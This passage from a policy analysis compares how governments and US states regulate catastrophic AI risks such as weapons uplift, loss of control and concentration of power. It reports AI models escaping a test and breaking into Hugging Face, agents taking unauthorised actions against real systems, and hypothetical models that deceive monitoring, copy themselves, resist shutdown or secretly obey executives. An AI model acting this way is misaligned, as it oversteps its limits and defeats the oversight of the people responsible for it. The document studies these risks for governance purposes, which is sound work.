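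One danger is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn some of this knowledge from their training data, and the framework warns that extremists or terrorists could obtain it from them if developers manage it badly. This is a danger of proliferation, or weapons uplift, and it can arise even when the model does exactly what its user asked.

The other concerns the AI system and is loss of control in the ordinary sense. The framework separately raises the possibility that future systems could acquire resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control. A reader who searched an English translation for "loss of control" and read only the weapons passage would wrongly conclude that China had redefined the problem as one about terrorists.

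The framework therefore names more dangers than the American order of June 2026, but it gives no agency new powers, and developers can ignore it without breaking the law. It could still guide later standards or binding measures, as Chinese guidance sometimes does.

### Speed, secrecy and the power to stop

The best argument for the security-based framing is that it allows officials to act quickly. On the evening of 12 June, after hearing of a dangerous flaw, officials wrote one letter, and both models were offline within hours. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission would normally begin with an informal talk and a request for documents. That process is sensible for a biased hiring tool, but too slow when strangers can already use a model to attack hospitals.

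Secrecy also helps in some cases. A company can fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption affects every system that uses that encryption until its owner replaces it, which can take years. Publishing the method for exploiting the weakness early would mainly help attackers. In December, officials and companies warned the public of a danger and said which standards to adopt, but kept the method secret. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking", and that judgement seems right for the cryptography. VandeHei also regards the NSA as the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models for such dangers.

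However, the power to stop, like an EU recall, does little about a model people have already downloaded, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of such models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

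Speed had a cost too. For two weeks, the people who defend power grids and banks could not use Mythos 5 either.

### Accidents without an adversary

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, no foreign government was involved, and nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

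The June order offers little for such a case. Its criminal provision concerns anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, and federal hacking law generally requires intent to gain access, which an engineer who set up a careless test did not have. The review concerns a model's release, but these models did their damage during testing. Anthropic's promises of 30 June might have covered part of this case, since they include reporting security risks, but only Anthropic made them.

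Security measures against theft also partly protect against a model breaking out of a test, because strong isolation contains models as well as blocking intruders. A security official might add that a model able to break out is also one that a spy would want to steal. But staff watching for intruders will not necessarily notice a trusted system behaving strangely, and a government that treats its own developers as national assets has some reason not to look too closely.

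The security framing also gives the public little information. The cyber threshold is classified and the review framework is unpublished. The public read the June letter because Bloomberg obtained it, and learned of the cryptography request from unnamed sources. Secrecy protects methods, but it also hides mistakes. Texas's ban on disclosing ammonium nitrate stores similarly kept the information from neighbours as well as bombers. A hospital that buys a model cannot find out whether the NSA once rejected an earlier version. Congress has little more access, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask what the framework contained. In China, developers submit filings and assessments to the regulator, and citizens have even fewer ways to learn what these contain.

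### Military AI and nuclear command

Most civilian AI law leaves out the armed forces. In the EU this is partly because the treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. Another reason is that product-safety law aims to prevent products from injuring people, but weapons are meant to injure, and lawmakers have left the question of whom they may injure to the law of armed conflict. Market surveillance inspectors would also need access to classified systems. China's generative AI rules have much the same effect because they cover services to the public, which excludes missile systems.

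Whether the exclusion applies usually depends on how a system is used. The AI Act's exclusion does not cover systems that also have civilian uses, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to an army and to the public still has its civilian duties for that model.

Armed forces instead follow their own directives. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, a National Security Presidential Memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs US security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It also requires that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and so addresses loss of control through a requirement on the government's own purchases. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons.

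Governments have addressed AI in nuclear weapons mainly through political commitments. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep human control over decisions to use these weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle, the first time China had done so jointly with the United States. Congress then wrote a related policy into the annual defence law for 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. None of these texts provides for inspectors or penalties.

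These commitments to human control also concern the final decision more than what leads up to it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles meets their requirement for control, even if the warning is false and an AI system produced it.

### How the United States and China rate on the coverage scale

The American grades cover federal action only, because some states have laws of their own on frontier models.

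| Risk | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Named in advice only | Named in advice only |
| Loss of control | Named in advice only | Named in advice only |
| Offensive cyber capability | Named in advice only, with a contested power to stop foreign access | Named in advice only |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named |

Offensive cyber capability was the hardest to grade because the United States does not follow the order of the scale, in which a government first imposes a duty and then may give an authority the power to stop the activity. No federal law requires developers to test models for hacking ability or report it, but the Commerce Department stopped two models based on its reading of the export rules. If a court upheld that reading, the department's power would be secure, but developers would still have no duty to test or report.

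The same reading would also support action on weapons uplift, because the export rules have a parallel provision for items that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons abroad. The department could send a similar letter about a model that helps people make a pathogen, but it does not appear to have done so. For now, the federal government identifies this risk in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for officials to work with developers to evaluate models for it. Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA apply later, when someone tries to obtain the material.

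No such provision covers loss of control, because the export rules are based on who will receive a technology and what they will do with it. The American grade is generous, and relies on the June memorandum and the Action Plan's support for research into controlling AI.

China's grades are based on Framework 2.0. Chinese regulators can suspend a public chatbot, and might well do so if it began teaching people to make nerve agents, but the binding rules do not clearly require developers to test for this. The Cybersecurity Law bans supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model is not such a tool.

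Neither government's rules appear to treat concentration of power through AI as a danger. A law meant to protect the state is unlikely to list the state's own leaders among the threats. In the American case, Conner's example of the two party committees suggests that secret control over releases could itself add to that risk.

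## Which AI dangers does sector-by-sector regulation pick out?

Under the sectoral framing, AI has no regulator of its own. The medicines regulator oversees AI in medical devices and the banking supervisor oversees AI in banks, but nobody has the job of examining the model that both uses are built on. Britain is the clearest large example. It has one of the best teams in the world for testing frontier models, but that team has no legal power over the companies that make them.

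### Regulators with powers and an institute without them

A 2023 government white paper asked Britain's regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, within their existing mandates. It did not propose an AI statute or a new regulator. Schwab and colleagues found 16 British laws, guidance documents and strategies that deal with general-purpose AI. Only two are binding, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and neither puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

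The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It tests the models that companies choose to submit, and it cannot order a company to change a model or otherwise act on its findings. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Nor does it guarantee any action if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, control how a company trains or uses a model internally,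 require incident reports, or halt a release.

The institute's own position is not very secure either. In July 2026, the government disbanded the science and technology department, which the institute had been part of. Peers questioned that decision (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The institute survived, but it has no statute of its own, so a later government could probably shrink or close it without a vote in Parliament.

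In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, at first only four for thousands of mills. For AI, by contrast, the institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

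### Is there a British AI bill?

The government has no bill on frontier AI before Parliament and says it does not want one. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. Officials also fear that the institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Only days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

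Some evidence supports the worry about access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites a governance institute's finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the EU's AI Act can explain at most part of the EU's 11 per cent. South Korea has put binding duties on frontier developers, although it does not require independent testing, so the claim that no country could act alone is also too strong. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

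Earlier in the autumn the government gave a different reason for not legislating. Narayan told the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre people, because the country lacked the necessary data centres and power and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes lawyers who thought the copyright claim went too far. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner. A developer can also buy licences or train abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

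Copyright law exists to protect writers and photographers. A developer that paid all of them could lawfully train a model that nobody could control.

### Loss of control in a cybersecurity bill

Britain has come closest to a binding rule in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the duties of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The bill would let twelve sector regulators designate companies as "critical suppliers" to those services and regulate them, according to *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*, a summary by the trade association ADS. In October the government said it would explore using the bill against loss of control of AI. Ministers would also look at how to have near misses reported, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

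The government tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as one of the energy company's critical suppliers.

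The bill was still not law in early December. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to take the bill up again. Even on Smith's reading, the rules would cover a developer only because of its customers, so a model still in testing, or one that no essential service used, would fall outside them however dangerous it was.

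In September, ministers were also exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). This more direct power would let them stop access, and it would rest on the security-based framing rather than the sectoral one.

### Why a medicines regulator misses the model

A software company might use a general-purpose model to build a tool that suggests drug doses, and a bank might use the same model to build a customer assistant. The model might also be able to give expert help with making a pathogen more dangerous.

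A medicines regulator will ask whether the doses an AI system recommends are right, which patients they are wrong for, and whether doctors can spot a mistake. A banking supervisor will ask whether a bank's AI assistant misleads customers and whether the bank could keep operating if its AI supplier failed. Both are good at checking these things, and either might find a fault and keep the product off the market until the firm fixed it.

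Neither is likely to find out about the pathogens. The model acquired that ability when the developer trained it, before the software company or the bank had bought anything, and every product built on the model inherits it. The dosing tool may never reveal the ability, because it only passes on questions about doses. If an inspector did discover it, the regulator could refuse to approve the dosing tool, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

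Incident reports have the same limitation. A medicines regulator hears about harm to patients, and a banking supervisor hears about outages and fraud. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure, however serious, may trigger no reporting duty if it involves no data breach, interrupted service or suspicious transaction. A model copying itself to an outside server could be such a failure. The fertiliser in West, Texas, similarly fell outside the federal accident rules.

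### Counting the rules in twenty jurisdictions

Britain could be unusual, so a broader count is useful. Schwab and colleagues searched official texts from nineteen countries and the EU between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and sent the results for each jurisdiction to an outside expert for review. They looked for four things: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models or check claims about them, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

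The counts include every provision that addresses loss of control or weapons uplift, even if the rest of the document is about AI in general. They exclude all defence and national security rules, because these are often unpublished and a researcher cannot distinguish a secret rule from one that does not exist. The counts therefore describe only civilian law, and would miss, say, a classified British rule on testing models for help with nuclear weapons.

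The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law that is in force, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no such provisions of their own.

Of the 144 responsible bodies that the documents name, close to four in five had mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. Only 31 were created for AI. Four of these have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, so the British institute is typical in lacking that power.

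Prohibitions follow a similar pattern, with 90 banning a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Lawmakers found it easiest to extend existing bans, such as those on making abusive images of children, to cover AI, but they had no existing law to extend to software that resists being switched off. The type of ban also affects timing, because testers can check for a capability before release, while police can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it.

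The provisions on risk assessment are the best guide to which dangers governments had in mind. One provision can list several risks, so the figures overlap.

| Risk named | Risk-assessment provisions |
|---|---|
| Risks in general | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cybersecurity | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Weapons uplift | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

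Five of the eleven provisions on loss of control are EU rules that apply before a model's release, and so are five of the eleven on weapons uplift. Outside the EU, the catastrophic risks appear mostly in provisions that direct the government itself to monitor them. Tests that would detect these risks are even rarer. Only the British institute's published approach and the EU's Code of Practice include tests that measure uplift. Four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those are in a framework that the Australian state of New South Wales wrote for its own agencies.

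Companies can face more pressure to comply than a document's formal status suggests. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A 2026 Japanese guideline requires firms that sell generative AI to the government to test it before release and again after a major update. India's nine documents cover online platforms, computer emergencies, banking and national policy. Only one is binding, and it governs platforms rather than developers.

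The study has several weaknesses. It is a working paper, and a language model helped extract 471 of the 587 records, although a researcher checked each one against the original text. Its categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well. It generally counts one provision per section of a document, so its totals reflect how much governments have written more than how much they demand. It also doesn't measure compliance with the law. The most reliable result is the low share of binding provisions, 22 per cent, since many documents would have to be misread for the true share to be a majority.

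### South Korea binds developers without naming a catastrophe

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU to have put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Framework Act of 2025, with a decree of January 2026, requires companies to assess and manage a model's risks if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is state of the art, and could have sufficiently severe effects. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and reaching it is enough for a model to be presumed covered. A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore normally come under the EU's rules but not South Korea's.

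The Korean act does not name any catastrophic risk. According to Schwab and colleagues, it refers to risks in general and to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Because an epidemic is a matter of public health, a determined ministry could ask a developer about pathogens. But a developer could plausibly claim to have complied if it had checked its model for bias and for errors in hospitals, without ever testing whether the model could help people build weapons or would resist being shut down. If the developer were wrong, it would face only a small fine, of at most 30 million won (about $20,000).

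The researchers are inconsistent about whether South Korea requires developers to evaluate their models. They write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU does so, but in their findings they list Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty. The abstract is probably more accurate, because Article 30 is mainly about certification, which companies only have to try to obtain.

The act, though it covers AI in general, did not create a channel for reporting serious incidents either. Korea's financial supervisor filled this gap for banks and other financial firms with voluntary guidelines, which ask them to report at once if an AI incident has spread through the financial system or might do so. The guidelines cover near misses, which few AI rules do, but they apply to only one industry. A general rule for the largest models was still out for consultation in July.

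### Concentration of power

Seizing control of a country has always required many helpers, including soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did most of this work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group could seize control with fewer people's cooperation. The group might be a government that ignores an election result, or a company whose models run much of the state.

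This need not kill anyone, so it is less obviously catastrophic than a pandemic. The case for including it is that the victims might never be able to reverse it, and that governments nobody could remove have killed more people than all but a few accidents.

Competition authorities come closest to having this as their job. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies to understand how the market for large models is structured. But a competition authority is concerned with prices, choice and rivals' access to the market. If one of five successful AI companies secretly trained its models to put its executives' orders first, and then sold them to ministries and the police, competition would still look healthy. An electoral regulator would have no unlawful campaign material to investigate, and a data protection authority might find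 no misuse of personal data. If the models put the cabinet's orders first instead, the regulators would be investigating the people who appoint their heads and set their budgets.

Even five provisions may be an overcount. Schwab and colleagues counted rules about market concentration if the risk could damage a whole sector and the wider economy, so some of the five may concern business dependence on a few suppliers more than political control. They also excluded defence, which is a particular problem here because a rule requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders would be one of the more useful safeguards.

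### What sector regulators do well

Financial supervision shows the sectoral approach at its best. Schwab and colleagues found five financial documents on AI, from Britain, India, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None is a statute, but four come from bodies with enforcement powers, and banks take them seriously. A bank in the Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. The supervisor already knows the firms, has inspectors who visit them, and could issue guidance without waiting for a parliament to pass a law.

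Existing regimes can also be more sophisticated than new ones. Some financial rules require firms to look for common causes across separate incidents. None of the AI documents in the study requires this for incidents across different models. Regulators can also adapt old reporting duties, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did when it told banks to report suspicions involving deepfakes or generative AI, so that banks don't have to guess whether the older rules apply.

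Sector regulators also have relevant expertise. Someone who has spent twenty years on drug safety knows which dosing errors kill people, and a new AI agency would have to hire that person or do without that knowledge. The agency could also leave hospitals with two sets of instructions about the same device. In a country with no frontier developer, it might have little to do at home. Reynolds argued similarly that having rules but no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

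These are good reasons to leave dosing tools and bank assistants to the regulators who understand them, but they give little reason to leave the underlying general-purpose model to those regulators too. Of the 97 provisions Schwab and colleagues found in documents that govern a single sector, only four called for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, three in Singapore and one in Britain, and none of the four was enforceable. Regulators gain expertise from the harms they already handle, and no industry has yet had a loss of control over AI.

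### How Britain, South Korea, Japan and India rate on the coverage scale

| Risk | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Named in advice only | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named in advice only | Not named |
| Offensive cyber capability | Named in advice only | Not named |
| Concentration of power | Not named, except as market power | Not named |

South Korea gets lower grades than Britain, despite having a stronger law, because the grades depend first on whether a government has named the risk. Britain names most of the catastrophic risks, though in documents that don't bind developers, whereas South Korea places a general duty on developers and lets them decide what it includes. If South Korea's science ministry issued rules telling developers to test for weapons uplift, the country would get at least the third grade for that risk without passing another act.

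Japan and India cannot score above "named in advice only" for any of the four dangers, because neither puts a binding duty on developers. India gets that grade for loss of control because its 2025 guidelines recommend that a person approve an AI system's critical actions. Japan gets it for weapons uplift, offensive cyber capability and models that copy themselves, all of which appear in the voluntary code for developers that the G7 agreed under Japan's chairmanship in 2023.

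Britain's grade for loss of control is the most likely of these to change. If the cybersecurity bill passes and Smith has read the new clause correctly, regulators could require model testing, but only from developers whose models an essential service uses.

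## What do laws written for catastrophic AI risk cover?

British and South Korean law would cover a catastrophic AI risk indirectly, through rules on suppliers to essential services or a general duty to manage risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address catastrophic risk directly. The binding text of all three explicitly includes weapons uplift and loss of control, so they are the main American counterexample to the claim that these risks are unregulated. But as of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

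### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the next bill, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

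*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, or act too late if they wait for evidence. SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know about the risks so that later laws can rest on better evidence. Companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The report is well informed but not neutral. One contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works at the state office that receives incident reports under the law.

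### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, the law covers a company that uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the original training and another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to improve the model afterwards, because the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

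A catastrophic risk, under the statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- Give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
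- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, which fits the usual meaning of uplift. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These thresholds are low for a catastrophe. Chin's was several million deaths, whereas an industrial accident as large as the explosion in West, Texas, might meet California's, depending on how many of the 260 injuries were serious. A low threshold is an advantage in a safety law, because a developer that looks for ways its model could hurt 51 people will also find most of the ways it could kill a million.

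### Testing the definition

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry keeps failing to make a nerve agent. A frontier model finds and corrects his mistake, which no published source would have done. He releases the agent in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 45. The case meets the definition because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and 57 people were killed or seriously injured in a single incident. The developer's duties begin long before the attack, because the definition concerns the risk of such an incident, and the developer must describe how it tests for and reduces that risk.

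Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent built on a frontier model, and 200,000 small firms let it pay their bills without supervision. A flaw in its training leads the agent to divert money. Over ten months each firm loses about $6,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. The statute lists theft by an unsupervised model, and the total exceeds the $1 billion threshold. But the definition requires a single incident, and the statute does not explain what that means. The state could argue that one flaw makes one incident. The developer would reply that there were 200,000 incidents of $6,000 each. On that reading the case falls outside the definition, although the same loss in one afternoon would have met it.

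A less obvious gap is that the law covers a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang supervised each step as a frontier model shut down hospital computers, and 60 patients died, the case would fall outside the definition unless the model had also escaped someone's control. The law sets no such condition on help with weapons. The EU's Code of Practice covers help with large cyberattacks whether or not a person is in charge, which seems the better rule because the harm is the same either way.

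The compute threshold also leaves out capable models that took fewer operations to train. Because the duties apply to particular models, a company could have full duties for an old model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and none for a more capable successor that took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The successor would exceed the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

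### What a developer has to do

A large frontier developer has four main duties under SB 53:

1. It publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework has to describe how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects the model from theft.
2. It publishes a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
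3. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing.
4. It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

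The most unusual duty covers developers' internal use of their own models. China's rules for generative AI exempt models that the public cannot use, and it is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers them. California's law expressly includes the risk that a model used internally gets around its developer's oversight, so a developer cannot avoid the law by never releasing its most dangerous model.

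SB 53 places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's penalty section covers only large developers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment and little revenue would have to report a loss of control that injured someone, though SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

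California's maximum penalty for large developers is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, that is 0.005 per cent of turnover, while the EU's rules allow a fine of up to $600 million. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, and a lawsuit can harm a company's reputation more than its finances, but California's penalty alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

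Whistleblowers may therefore matter more than fines. A developer must not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The weakness is that the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

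### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some model releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, who amended it in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. The bill also lost an audit requirement during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

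Illinois restored the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Much of the technology industry had lobbied against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
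| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

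All three states define catastrophic risk the same way, so the hypothetical cases would have the same results in New York and Illinois.

The most useful addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a new office, funded by developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. The act also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the safety framework, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. The period for reporting an incident starts when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is sure.

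Under the act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Although this rule looks like a licence, the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for rejecting one. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which one chamber sent to the other, has a nearly identical rule.

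Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit like the one in Illinois. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor must have no financial stake in the developer and must have access to people with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

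The audit covers only compliance, though, and the developer writes much of what it has to comply with. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards only once a model can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a pathogen. It then releases a model that cannot do this but would greatly help a trained biologist. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework. The auditor may recommend improvements in compliance, but the bill does not require an assessment of whether the developer set its threshold in the right place.

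### Incident reports in California and Europe

All three state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four events: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed, and it counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

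*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared these categories with the EU's. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, the two systems use different categories of harm, and neither "catastrophic risk" nor "critical safety incident" has a direct counterpart in EU law. The table applies the two legal definitions to invented events.

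| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident under the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring system, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt yet | No | No, though the Code of Practice covers serious security breaches |
| A model's wrong medical advice leads to one death | No | Yes |
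| A model rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Yes, as a violation of fundamental rights |

The differences in reporting rules follow the framings fairly closely. European lawmakers were thinking of individual victims, so a single death is enough to require a report. In California, where lawmakers were thinking of disasters, a single death must be reported only if it involved stolen model weights or loss of control of the model. A developer that operates in both places needs two sets of reporting criteria, and California officials who receive a report cannot assume that EU officials have received one too.

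Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ between the EU and California. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's ordinary deadline is fifteen days, whatever the harm.

A more serious weakness is that both systems mostly take effect only after harm is confirmed. A developer whose weights have been stolen knows about the theft at once but may never learn whether the thieves hurt anyone, and the people who treat the victims may not know that a stolen model was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and recommend that some events trigger international escalation immediately, including the theft of a dangerous model's weights, expert-level help with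 a weapon, and a model evading its developer's control. This is sensible and would add little burden for developers, because such events should be rare.

Incidents in 2026 suggest that unclear definitions already affect reporting. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this partly to doubt about what the duty to report covers. It is similarly unclear whether California's definition covers the July break-in at Hugging Face, over which the state sued OpenAI in November. Nobody is known to have died, and the models were taking a hacking test, so whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would depend on whether the models had deceived the company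 and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

### Harms that add up slowly

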